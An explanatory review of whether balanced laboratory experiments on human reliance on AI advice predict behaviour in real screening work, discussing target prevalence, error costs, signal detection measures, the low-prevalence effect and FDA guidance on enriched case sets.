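# Rare threats and costly misses: do laboratory studies of human-AI decisions predict real use?

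## What the experiments measure, and how rarity and error costs enter

In human-AI decision-making, an AI system gives advice on a case and a person makes the final decision. For example, software might mark a suspicious shape in a bag for an airport screener, or a patch on a mammogram for a radiologist. Researchers study this largely through experiments in which volunteers judge a series of cases with an AI's help. The researchers count how often the volunteers accept or overrule good and bad advice.

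The mix of cases in the laboratory usually differs from the mix at work. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of cases that contain the target, such as a weapon, a cancer or a false identity. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of visual search experiments, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) give prevalences well below 1% for cancer screening and airport baggage checks, against a typical laboratory baseline of 50%. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Experimenters also commonly count a false alarm (answering "present" when the target is absent) and a miss (answering "absent" when it is present) as one error each, though their consequences at work can be very different. Landy points out in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter, that a baggage screener's false alarm leads to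 a closer search and an annoyed passenger, while a miss can lead to an attempt to blow up the plane. Researchers disagree about how far findings from balanced cases and equally weighted errors carry over to such work.

### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, a participant sees a case and gives a first answer. The AI's advice then appears, the participant confirms or changes the answer, and the researcher scores the final answer against the truth. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them asked for an answer both before and after the advice. Without the first answer, a researcher cannot tell whether a participant followed the AI or would have given the same answer anyway.

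In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants made eight financial decisions. After each first choice they received either substantive advice or the message "No advice available", then saw the scenario again with their choice already filled in and could keep or change it. The experimenters varied the advice over the first six decisions and measured how readily people accepted it in the last two. Participants never learned whether their answers were right. The paper defends this as realistic because feedback in professional settings comes late or never.

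*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) comes closer to threat detection. Its participants used the wing taper, wing tips and tail of an aircraft to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They then received a recommendation from a "team member", either an AI or a human analyst. The experimenters independently varied the recommendation's source, confidence (high or low) and accuracy, which gives eight kinds of advice, four of them wrong. If participants met all eight equally often, the adviser was right half of the time, no better than chance. Such a design supplies plenty of wrong advice to study, but the aid is far less accurate than any an airport would use.

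Experimenters also choose cases for their difficulty. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, used prediction tasks on which unaided people score 60–70%, chosen to be understandable yet challenging. This is a sensible way to leave room for advice to help or harm, but it means the mix of cases suits the measurement rather than matching what people see at work. The participants differ from the workforce as well. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were lay users or crowd workers, and in seven the researchers simulated the AI. The most common measure, used in 16 of the 22, was accuracy, the share of final answers that were right.

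### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. To measure both, researchers sort cases by whether the person's first answer and the AI's advice were each right or wrong, then look at the person's final answer.

| First human answer | AI advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
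| Right | Wrong | Person rightly kept the answer | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Person rightly took the advice | Under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Agreement: no evidence of reliance | Person dropped a shared right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Person dropped a shared wrong answer | Agreement: no evidence of reliance |

The top two rows are the informative ones. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the person and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. It therefore uses two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. When the person's first answer is wrong and the AI's advice is right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches. When the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share of cases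 in which the person keeps their answer. A perfect user scores 1 on both.

An older, looser count is still about as common. It treats every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had already given that answer. If the AI errs in 100 cases and a participant has independently made the same error in 30 of them, the loose count would record 30 over-reliances even if the advice changed no answers. The labels also vary. Raees and Papangelis found three names in the literature for cases where a person starts out wrong, receives right advice and ends up right: "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance".

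In some experiments, participants never give an answer before seeing the AI's advice. For these, *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of advice-taking data, estimates acceptance by comparing people who received advice with a control group who did not. Suppose 60% of the control group answer a case correctly and the AI is right. Advice could then raise the figure by at most 40 points. If 80% of the advised group answer correctly, the advice produced 20 of those 40 points, so the estimated acceptance rate is one half.

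None of these measures distinguishes a missed threat from a false alarm. A screener who correctly answers "weapon" but switches to "clear" after wrong AI advice has over-relied once, and so has one who correctly answers "clear" but switches to "weapon" after wrong advice and opens a harmless bag. Relative self-reliance falls by the same amount in either case.

### What "ecological validity" means

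Critics often say that laboratory studies lack ecological validity, which now refers to how closely a study's conditions and findings match the setting it should inform. Egon Brunswik (1903–1955), the psychologist who coined the term, used it differently. He was interested in how people infer things they cannot observe directly from cues that they can. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, a commentary on a 2019 article by Shamay-Tsoory and Mendelsohn, uses the example of judging another person's age, where a cue's ecological validity is its correlation with the person's actual age. In this sense, ecological validity is a property of the environment, not of an experiment.

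Brunswik used a separate term, representative design, for making an experiment resemble the conditions to which its author wants to generalise. Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist who spent decades defending Brunswik's ideas, objected that later writers had merged this with ecological validity. Hammond (1978), in *Psychology's Scientific Revolution*, dated the change to about 1974 and complained that authors were by then attaching "ecological validity" to problems, experiments, theories and results alike. The distinction matters because representative design has a procedure, which is to define the target conditions and then sample from them. Calling a study "ecologically valid" because it somehow resembles the "real world" involves no procedure, and Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, dismissed such claims as nonsensical.

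The procedure reflects what Brunswik called a double standard. Psychologists take care to sample enough people to generalise to other people, but they generalise to other situations from only a handful of situations. In one of Hammond's 1978 examples, 118 participants all rated the same person. Reliance experiments show a milder form of this imbalance. The 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review averaged about 309 participants each, while *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* gave each participant eight decisions.

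Brunswik, as quoted by Hammond, asked experimenters to make representative "the range, but better also the distribution" of each variable. This requirement bears directly on rare targets. A set of scans in which half show a tumour covers the range, since both kinds of scan appear, but gets the distribution wrong. Whether that matters for a particular conclusion is an empirical question, and appealing to "ecological validity" does not help to answer it. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, advise researchers to name the specific context they are interested in instead of appealing to the real world in general. For screening and monitoring work, the features to name are prevalence and the costs of the two errors.

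### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, separates two reasons an observer may miss a target. The observer may be unable to tell targets from other cases, or may require a great deal of evidence before answering "present". The theory represents everything the observer perceives in a case as one number, the strength of the evidence, which varies even among cases of the same kind. In the standard version, this number follows one bell curve for cases without a target and another, of the same width but centred higher, for cases with one. Because the curves overlap, some errors are unavoidable.

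Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two centres in units of the curves' standard deviation. The criterion, c, is the point on the evidence scale above which the observer answers "present", with zero lying midway between the centres. A positive c means that the observer leans towards "absent", which brings more misses and fewer false alarms. Researchers recover both quantities from the hit rate H, the share of targets found, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of target-free cases called "present":

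d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve. An observer with H = 84% and F = 16% has z-values of about +1 and −1, so d′ is about 2 and c is 0. The conversion fails for rates of 0 or 1, which have no finite z-value. Rare targets make such rates likely, because the hit rate may then be based on only a few cases. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake identity cards, the researchers replaced a rate of 0 with 2/N and a rate of 1 with 1 − 2/N, where N is the number of trials of that type.

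Work on AI advice uses the same symbols with another meaning. In *Beyond AI advice*, a "hit" is accepting correct advice and a "false alarm" is accepting wrong advice, and both are counted only where the person and the AI at first disagreed. A high d′ in this sense means that the person can tell good advice from bad, but it does not measure how well they can tell a tumour from healthy tissue.

### The best criterion

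Where should an observer put the criterion? Suppose that correct answers cost nothing, and let p be the prevalence. Given the evidence in a case, the expected cost of answering "present" is the probability that there is no target times the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of answering "absent" is the probability that there is a target times the cost of a miss. An ideal observer chooses the cheaper answer. By Bayes' rule, that amounts to answering "present" whenever the evidence is at least β times likelier to arise with a target than without one, where

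β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

For two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of that likelihood ratio is d′ times the distance from the midpoint, so the best criterion is

c = ln β / d′

Landy derives a more general form of the same rule, with separate values for all four outcomes. The table applies the rule to an observer with d′ = 2.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | β | Best c | Targets found | False-alarm rate |
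|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | Equal | 99 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 50% | Ten times | 0.1 | −1.15 | 98% | 56% |

The observer distinguishes targets from harmless cases equally well in every row. When half the cases hold a target and both errors are equally costly, the best policy finds 84% of the targets. When only one case in a hundred holds a target and the costs stay equal, the best policy misses nine targets in ten, because almost every moderately suspicious case is harmless and a false alarm counts as much as a miss. Raising the cost of a miss moves the criterion the other way, so the observer flags more cases. Landy observes that baggage screeners and radiologists face both rare targets and costly misses. These two factors multiply in β, so they can cancel out. He adds that people seem ill-equipped to find the best criterion when prevalence is far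 from 50%.

The equal-cost row at 1% also shows the problem with using accuracy as a score. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases contain targets. Someone who always answers "absent" without looking makes 100 errors and is 99% correct. The ideal observer for equal costs makes about 95 errors (90 misses and 5 false alarms), which improves accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. An observer who keeps the balanced criterion of c = 0 finds 84 of the 100 targets but raises about 1,570 false alarms, for an accuracy of 84%. The observer who finds most of the targets therefore scores far below the one who never looks. If a miss costs a hundred times as much as a false alarm, the order reverses, because always answering "absent" costs as much as 10,000 false alarms and the balanced criterion costs as much as about 3,200.

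### What an alarm is worth

Prevalence also changes what the AI's advice means. Consider an aid that flags 90% of targets and wrongly flags 10% of the cases without one. Over 10,000 cases, it produces these results:

| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Targets missed | 500 | 10 |
| False alarms | 500 | 990 |
| Harmless cases cleared | 4,500 | 8,910 |
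| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 8% |
| Share of "clear" verdicts that are right | 90% | 99.9% |

The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right. It falls from 90% to about 8%, although the aid has not changed, because the same 10% error rate now applies to 9,900 harmless cases instead of 5,000. Von Felten and colleagues give the textbook example of mammography. If a test detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, and 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive once have the disease. Physicians asked for that probability often give the test's hit rate instead.

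The aid is 90% accurate in both columns, so participants can accurately be told that "the AI is right nine times out of ten" at either prevalence. But the mix of errors changes with prevalence. At 50%, half of the aid's errors are misses and half are false alarms. At 1%, 990 of its 1,000 errors are false alarms, so a measure of over-reliance taken on representative cases would mostly record how people respond to false alarms. A person could make the dangerous mistake of accepting a wrong "clear" in only ten of 10,000 cases.

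Measured under-reliance also changes with prevalence, even for someone who makes the best possible use of the aid. Suppose the ideal observer, with d′ = 2 and equal costs, uses the aid, and the aid's errors are unrelated to the observer's own evidence within both targets and harmless cases. In the balanced set, the odds after an alarm are nine to one that a target is present, and the observer should accept 98% of the correct alarms. At 1% prevalence, the odds after an alarm are eleven to one against a target, and the same observer should accept only 42% of the correct alarms. A researcher who counted rejected correct alarms would therefore report under-reliance of 2% in the balanced experiment and 58% in the low-prevalence one.

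## The case that balanced tasks mislead

Even an ideal observer uses an AI aid differently when targets become rare, because each alarm is more likely to be false. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual attention at Harvard Medical School, and his colleagues argue that ordinary people also give up searching sooner and want more evidence before they report a target. If so, people in an experiment where half the images contain a target search in a way that screening staff rarely do. Mueller, Carragher and colleagues make the same argument about face matching, where the rare target is someone using another person's identity.

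Most of the evidence concerns people working without AI. Applying it to AI advice also involves some arithmetic about the errors an AI makes.

### Misses rise as targets become rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 observers to look for tools among other objects. The images were overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, later explained that his group designed them to capture some of the clutter and ambiguity of X-rays. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. False alarms also became less frequent as tools became rarer.

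Earlier vigilance research had also suggested that people overlook rare signals, but those signals appeared only briefly. In a search task of this kind, the image normally stays on the screen until the observer answers, so an observer who missed a tool could have kept looking for it.

Observers missed more tools at low prevalence even when they had had about the same amount of practice at finding them. At 1% prevalence, only about 20 of the 2,000 images each observer judged held a tool, so the researchers tested whether lack of practice explained the misses by comparing similar numbers of targets at different prevalences. Observers missed 41% across 40 targets at 1% prevalence and 11% across 34 targets at 34% prevalence.

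In another experiment, the team mixed several kinds of target that appeared at different rates. Observers missed 11% of the most common kind, 25% of the next most common and 52% of the rarest. Finding common targets regularly did not keep them alert to the rare ones.

With 20 targets per observer, one extra miss raises an observer's miss rate by five percentage points, so the individual figures are rough. Later work has supported the general finding. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe put the miss rate at 30–40% when targets appear on 1–2% of trials, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists experiments that found the effect with letters, simple lines, moving displays, baggage X-rays, mammograms and skin lesions. Caruso and colleagues address in their meta-analysis how far the effect depends on telling observers whether each answer was right.

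Professional training does not remove the effect. Wolfe reports that when his group slipped test cases into radiologists' normal workload, the radiologists missed more than twice the share of cancers that they missed in a test session where half of the cases were cancers. Newly trained airport screeners and cytologists reading cervical smears showed similar patterns. Drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

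Wolfe suggests that rarity may account for perhaps half of the errors in cancer screening. He based this figure on the radiologists missing 30% of the test cancers during normal work, close to the 20–30% that screening programmes are estimated to miss. The extrapolation is rough because his group chose fairly subtle cancers for the test.

A rational observer would accept some increase in misses when targets are rare. Suppose an observer finds 93% of targets at 50% prevalence, as Wolfe's observers did, and has a neutral criterion. Their d′ is then about 2.95. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best criterion at 1% prevalence is ln 99 / 2.95, or about 1.56, which would lead the observer to miss 53% of the targets. Wolfe's observers missed 30%, so by this standard they were not cautious enough about answering "present".

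That standard does not suit screening, where a missed cancer or weapon is far worse than a needless check. Wolfe therefore argues that fewer false alarms do not easily make up for the extra misses. The strength of his case depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, as well as on the miss rates.

### Ultra-rare targets

Prevalence figures usually give the rate of all targets combined, but a screener looks for many kinds of target, and each kind is rarer than the total. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, give an example from mammography. About 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, while fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one sign of possible cancer. A radiologist who read 4,000 mammograms a year would see fewer than two cases of architectural distortion.

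Such targets are almost impossible to study in an ordinary laboratory, because at 0.1% prevalence an experimenter needs 1,000 images to show one target. Mitroff and Biggs used Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect simulated X-rays of carry-on bags for items such as scissors, water bottles, guns and dynamite. The game had supplied data from about 200 million trials, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science.

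Players searched bags for 78 kinds of illegal item. When a kind appeared in more than 1% of bags, they found it 92% of the time. Thirty kinds each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags, and players found these only 27% of the time.

Each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered detection by roughly the same number of percentage points. This logarithmic relationship accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection. A researcher who measured detection only for items with frequencies above 1% would have seen little sign of the problem.

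This evidence is limited because the players were using a phone app, where missing a virtual stick of dynamite harms nobody. The game's item frequencies were also not randomly assigned by an experimenter, so some rare items may have been harder to recognise for other reasons, such as their shape. The mixed-target experiment by Wolfe and colleagues is much smaller but had a similar result, so the game's design is less likely to explain the whole effect.

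X-ray machines at real checkpoints further complicate the comparison with the laboratory by projecting fictional threats into images of real bags for quality control. Screeners therefore see threats more often than the tiny rate of real ones, though still in well under 50% of bags. Mitroff concluded that searchers are highly sensitive to how often each individual item appears. If he is right, projecting more threats overall may do little to help screeners find a kind of weapon that seldom appears among the projections.

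### Two thresholds

Someone searching a cluttered image judges one object after another until they find a target or give up and answer "absent". In *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed that prevalence affects both the decision criterion, which is how much evidence the searcher needs before accepting an object as a target, and the quitting threshold, which is how long they search before answering "absent".

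When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before calling an object a target, and they stop looking sooner. These changes cause different kinds of misses. A screener with a strict decision criterion may look straight at a gun and take it for a hairdryer, while one with a low quitting threshold may clear the bag without looking at the gun.

Wolfe and Van Wert found that observers' criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, but their sensitivity (d′) and the time they took to report a target did not. They concluded that a model in which prevalence affects only one overall criterion does not fit. At very high prevalence the criterion moved the other way, and observers made more false alarms and fewer misses.

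Eye tracking gives some idea of how much each threshold contributes. In 2016, Peltier and Becker recorded eye movements during a search with targets at 10% prevalence. Observers had never looked at the target in 76% of the misses, and in the rest they had looked at it but failed to recognise or report it.

The stable d′ suggests that a balanced experiment may adequately measure how well people can distinguish targets from other objects. But the experiment would still give a poor estimate of the share of targets they would find at work, because that share also depends on the two thresholds.

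Researchers still dispute what causes the low prevalence effect. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes the effect in moving displays to the evidence threshold alone. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence by 60 members of the public and attributed most misses to lapses of attention. Under either explanation, performance depends on how often targets appear, so neither supports generalising from a balanced task.

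Fleck and Mitroff objected in 2007 that some observers see the rare target but answer "absent" too quickly, out of habit. When allowed to correct their last response, observers could catch their mistakes. If many laboratory misses are slips of this kind, laboratory studies may overstate the danger in jobs where a person can go back to a case. Slips are a less convincing explanation for the radiologists' results, which came from normal clinical work.

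### What people learn about an AI

Prevalence also determines which of an AI's errors people see. Take again the aid that flags 90% of targets and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases, and suppose that a participant judges 200 cases with it. On average the aid would give this advice:

| In 200 cases | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 90 | 1.8 |
| False alarms | 10 | 19.8 |
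| Correct "clear" verdicts | 90 | 178.2 |
| Misses | 10 | 0.2 |

The participant encounters about 20 errors at either prevalence. At 1%, however, only two of the 200 cases are targets, and each has a 10% chance of being missed, so about four in five participants would encounter no misses.

The two groups would have good reason to form different opinions of the same aid. Participants in the balanced task could learn that its alarms and its "clear" verdicts are equally trustworthy, while those at 1% prevalence could learn to expect false alarms and trust a "clear" verdict. The low-prevalence group might then start to dismiss alarms and stop checking cases the AI has cleared. Both habits would save effort on most days but be dangerous on the rare day when a target appears.

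Feedback at work would exaggerate the difference. When a screener opens a bag after a false alarm, they find that it was harmless. After a miss, the bag goes through and the screener may never learn of the mistake. Wolfe makes the same point about radiology, where a patient whose cancer the radiologist missed may leave the clinic and never return. A worker may therefore see hundreds of the aid's false alarms and none of its misses.

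These differences affect the over-reliance rate that an experiment reports. Suppose for simplicity that the participant's first answer was right in every case where the AI was wrong. Let m be the share of the AI's misses that the participant accepts, f the share of its false alarms that they accept, and w the share of the AI's errors that are misses. Then

over-reliance rate = w × m + (1 − w) × f

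For this aid, w is 50% in the balanced task and 1% when prevalence is 1%. The table compares two imaginary groups whose behaviour does not change with prevalence.

| | Misses accepted (m) | False alarms accepted (f) | Over-reliance at 50% prevalence | Over-reliance at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Group B | 20% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

A balanced experiment would report the same over-reliance for both groups. At 1% prevalence, Group B would appear three times as over-reliant as Group A. Yet Group A is more dangerous at a checkpoint, because its members let through three times as many of the weapons that they had spotted but the AI had missed. To fix the measure, researchers would therefore have to both make the experiment's prevalence realistic and count acceptance of misses separately from acceptance of false alarms, which the common measures of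 reliance do not do.

The values of m and f probably change when targets become rare, since rarity changes both how people search and what they learn about the AI. If so, researchers cannot measure m and f in a balanced experiment, where both kinds of error are plentiful, and then use the formula to calculate the over-reliance rate at any prevalence. People may come to distrust alarms after a long run of false ones, which would lower f, or stop checking "clear" verdicts after a long run of correct ones, which would raise m. Reweighting balanced data could not reveal either change, so researchers would need experiments with rare targets, such as recent ones on face matching with AI, to find out whether it happens.

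Rarity can also change whether the person or the AI is better at finding targets. Wolfe's observers found 93% of targets at 50% prevalence and 70% at 1%. A hypothetical aid that found 90% of targets at any prevalence would find slightly fewer than the observers did in the balanced task but far more at 1% prevalence.

The aid would also contribute more when targets were rare. If its misses were unrelated to the observers' own, and someone investigated every case that either flagged, the combined miss rate would be 0.7% at 50% prevalence and 3% at 1%. Of every 100 targets, the aid would catch 6.3 that the observers missed in the balanced task and 27 that they missed when targets were rare. A balanced experiment can thus understate the help an AI could give, just as it can understate the harm done by trusting its "clear" verdicts. The calculation assumes that people act on every alarm, but a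 long run of false alarms gives them a reason to ignore some of them.

The two-threshold account suggests that a box drawn around a suspicious object could help someone who would otherwise stop looking too soon, but would do less for someone who looks at the object and demands too much evidence to call it a weapon. A "clear" verdict might lead people to stop looking even earlier. In a balanced task, people already search for longer and accept weaker evidence, so these effects would be harder to observe.

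### How common balanced tasks are

Balanced tasks are the norm in visual search research. Wolfe and Van Wert note that targets appear on at least half of the trials in most experiments. Some tasks include a target on every trial, because the researcher wants to know how quickly people find it or what they can report about it.

Experiments on AI advice can use balanced tasks even when the researchers have screening work in mind. *Exploring Individual Differences in Reliance on AI-Assisted Visual Search* (Bancilhon, Siqi-Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites aviation security and medical diagnosis as examples of work that AI might assist. Its online participants searched for a letter T among Ls, with a target on 50% of trials. The team very likely knew of the problem, because one member, Mitroff, had documented the ultra-rare-item effect a decade earlier. The project examined differences between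 individuals, which requires many targets per person.

The same experiment shows how a balanced design can affect the AI as well as the participant. The researchers measured each person's hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections without assistance, then gave them an AI with matching accuracy to imitate settings in which the person and the AI are about equally capable. But a match made at 50% prevalence would probably not last at 1%, because the person's hit rate would likely fall while the simulated AI's would stay where the researchers had set it.

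It is harder to say how common balanced tasks are in human-AI research as a whole. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 100 papers and grouped their decision tasks by domain. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, assessed loan applications, forecast students' grades, chose films and recommended medicines for imaginary aliens. A minority of the tasks resembled threat or disease detection, such as checking images for cancer, monitoring computer networks for attacks, and deciding whether to freeze a bank account on suspicion of money laundering.

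Many of the other tasks have no rare target to miss. Someone estimating the number of jellybeans in a picture can be wrong by a larger or smaller amount, but cannot raise a false alarm. A complaint about prevalence is irrelevant to such work unless someone uses the results to predict how a screener or radiologist will treat an AI's advice.

Existing datasets also influence the choice of task. Lai and colleagues found several experiments that asked whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, a question from a widely used income dataset. They describe the threshold as outdated and somewhat arbitrary. Experimenters who use such a dataset without resampling it also keep its mix of cases, which may not match the mix in any decision people make at work.

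No review appears to have counted base rates across human-AI experiments. Lai and colleagues compare tasks by their risk, the expertise they require, their subjectivity, and whether the AI emulates human judgement or discovers its own patterns. Raees and Papangelis record the domain, the participants' expertise, the measures of reliance, and whether the AI was real or simulated. Neither review includes base rates among its categories. The claim that balanced tasks dominate research on AI advice therefore rests on individual experiments and on common practice in visual search research.

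Some researchers have begun to study imbalance directly. In an experiment with 46 participants, von Felten and colleagues found that an AI trained on unbalanced classes made it harder for people to judge when to rely on its advice, and that the AI's bias interacted with people's tendency to neglect base rates. The imbalance was in the AI's training data, where the prevalence of targets can differ from that in the cases people go on to judge.

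## The case for balanced and enriched tasks

Researchers who put a target in half of their cases often know that targets are much rarer at work. Medical regulators know this too, but still accept evidence from enriched case sets, in which targets are far more common than in practice. The obvious reason is cost, but defenders also argue that some results hold at any prevalence, that the rarity of targets and the harm from missing one can offset each other, and that many experiments never set out to predict error rates at work.

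### Collecting enough errors

To learn how people respond when an AI misses a target, a researcher needs the AI to miss some. The aid in the earlier examples misses 10% of targets, so it takes about 200 targets to produce 20 misses. Including 200 targets requires 400 cases at 50% prevalence and 20,000 at 1%. At ten seconds a case, one participant would need a little over an hour for the balanced set and about 56 hours for the 1% set.

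Twenty misses allow only a rough estimate of how often participants accept them. If participants accept ten, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points. Halving that margin would take 1,600 cases at 50% prevalence and 80,000 at 1%.

Real screening is even harder to reproduce in an experiment. Wolfe puts breast cancer at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America, so an experiment with 200 cancers would require between 50,000 and 67,000 mammograms. He considers it impractical to ask radiologists to read thousands of cases, since a radiologist might take a year to read that many at work.

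The 20,000 cases could, however, be divided among many people. The reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged about 309 participants, and a group of that size could cover 20,000 cases at 65 each. This would be enough to estimate an average acceptance rate. But about half of the participants would never see a target, and 65 cases would give them little time to learn how an aid behaves. The researchers also couldn't say much about differences between individuals.

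Sharing out the cases is harder with experts, who are scarce, but Wolfe's group found another way to study them. It slipped 100 test cases, half of them with cancer, into radiologists' normal work over many months, so that cancer stayed rare. Ordinary patients supplied nearly all of the harmless cases. The study needed the radiologists' consent and safeguards for patients. Even with this effort, an aid that finds 90% of cancers would miss only about five of the 50.

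*Development of practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low-prevalence situations* (2019) identified six designs that reduce either the total sample or the number of patients who undergo the most burdensome test. The designs carry different risks of bias. They are meant for evaluating diagnostic tests, so researchers would have to adapt them to study how people use advice.

Low-prevalence experiments are therefore expensive but possible. This explains why researchers prefer balanced tasks, but it is not a reason to expect the same results at 1% prevalence.

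### Measures that do not depend on prevalence

A better reason comes from signal detection theory. If rarity changes only the criterion, d′ measured in a balanced task also applies when targets are rare. Wolfe and Van Wert found this pattern in visual search, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable change in d′ when they pooled 29 publications.

Medical researchers more often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. Readers rate how confident they are that each case contains a target. The researchers then treat each rating in turn as the cut-off for answering "present" and calculate the resulting hit rate and false-alarm rate. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives the ROC curve.

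The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen target gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless case. It is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who always rates targets above harmless cases. As the *Receiver operator characteristic analysis primer* explains, the AUC does not depend on the reader's threshold. The ideal observer described earlier found 84% of targets in the balanced set and 10% at 1% prevalence, but both results lie on the same curve, which has an area of about 0.92.

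In 2003, a team led by David Gur tested whether the AUC stays the same when prevalence changes. Fourteen readers looked for lung nodules, pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and interstitial disease (which affects the tissue between the air sacs). The team varied the prevalence of each abnormality over five levels, from 21–28% down to 2–3%, and found no significant effect on the AUC.

In *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) reexamined the confidence ratings behind that result. The table lists the average ratings at the highest and lowest prevalence and their difference, which is calculated from the published figures.

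| Abnormality | Prevalence | Average rating when absent | Average rating when present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstitial disease | 28% | 17.4 | 34.8 | 17.4 |
| Interstitial disease | 3% | 21.1 | 38.8 | 17.7 |
| Nodule | 21% | 15.4 | 52.6 | 37.2 |
| Nodule | 2% | 20.1 | 57.6 | 37.5 |
| Pneumothorax | 21% | 4.7 | 59.8 | 55.1 |
| Pneumothorax | 2% | 6.0 | 61.7 | 55.7 |

The readers separated diseased from healthy cases about equally well at both prevalence levels, as defenders of enriched sets would hope. But their ratings rose as disease became rarer, whereas an ideal observer's would fall. The AUC did not reflect this shift because it depends only on how readers rank the cases, and ratings for diseased and healthy cases rose together.

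Another experiment changed what radiologists expected but kept the images the same. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues had 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest images twice. Fifteen of the images were abnormal. Depending on the group and the session, the team told the radiologists that 9, 15 or 22 were abnormal, or gave no number. The AUC did not differ significantly, according to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, a news report on the study. This is weak evidence about screening, because even the lowest number implied a prevalence of 30%.

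Gur's team used much lower prevalences, but its readers still knew they were in a study. The team later compared laboratory and clinical readings in *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) and concluded that laboratory performance may not represent clinical performance well.

### Why regulators accept enriched sets

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marks suspected targets in an image for a human reader. The FDA lists its guidance to manufacturers, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), as final, but the guidance is not legally binding.

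The guidance describes three kinds of study. A manufacturer can test the software in real clinical conditions, though the FDA accepts that this may be impractical when a disease is so rare that the study would need too many patients. The manufacturer can instead have clinicians read stored images from a set enriched with diseased cases, which the FDA calls "a possible surrogate for a field test". The third kind is a stress test, in which the set contains more difficult cases than usual.

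Typically, several clinicians read the images both with and without the software. If they see the same images in separate sessions, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that they forget the cases. It also recommends a summary of the ROC curve, such as the AUC, for the main analysis. The hit rate and false-alarm rate are secondary measures, and the FDA wants manufacturers to base them on explicit clinical decisions, such as whether to recall the patient, rather than on the clinicians' confidence ratings.

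This comparison also supports the use of enriched sets. Clinicians face the same artificial prevalence with and without the software, so any effect of that prevalence that is equal in both conditions cancels out. A manufacturer could then show that its software helps without knowing how many cancers clinicians miss at work. But rarity may not affect both conditions equally. In the earlier hypothetical calculation, the aid added about four times as many detections at 1% prevalence as at 50%.

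The FDA warns that enrichment will probably alter readers' performance. Readers who realise that disease is unusually common may change how they read, which researchers call context bias, and the FDA says this can distort even the AUC. It also says manufacturers must correct predictive values from an enriched set using a prevalence figure from another source. The FDA thus accepts enriched studies, despite their known biases, as a practical substitute for field tests that may be too large to run.

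### From d′ to missed targets

An airport needs to know how many weapons get through, which depends on the screeners' criterion as well as their d′. Willis (2012), in *Empirical evidence that disease prevalence may affect the performance of diagnostic tests*, raises the same problem for tests with an implicit threshold, where a doctor judges whether a result is positive or negative. If doctors move that threshold as prevalence changes, a hit rate from one clinic may not apply in another. Researchers can't solve this by assuming that people use the ideal criterion, because Wolfe's observers did not.

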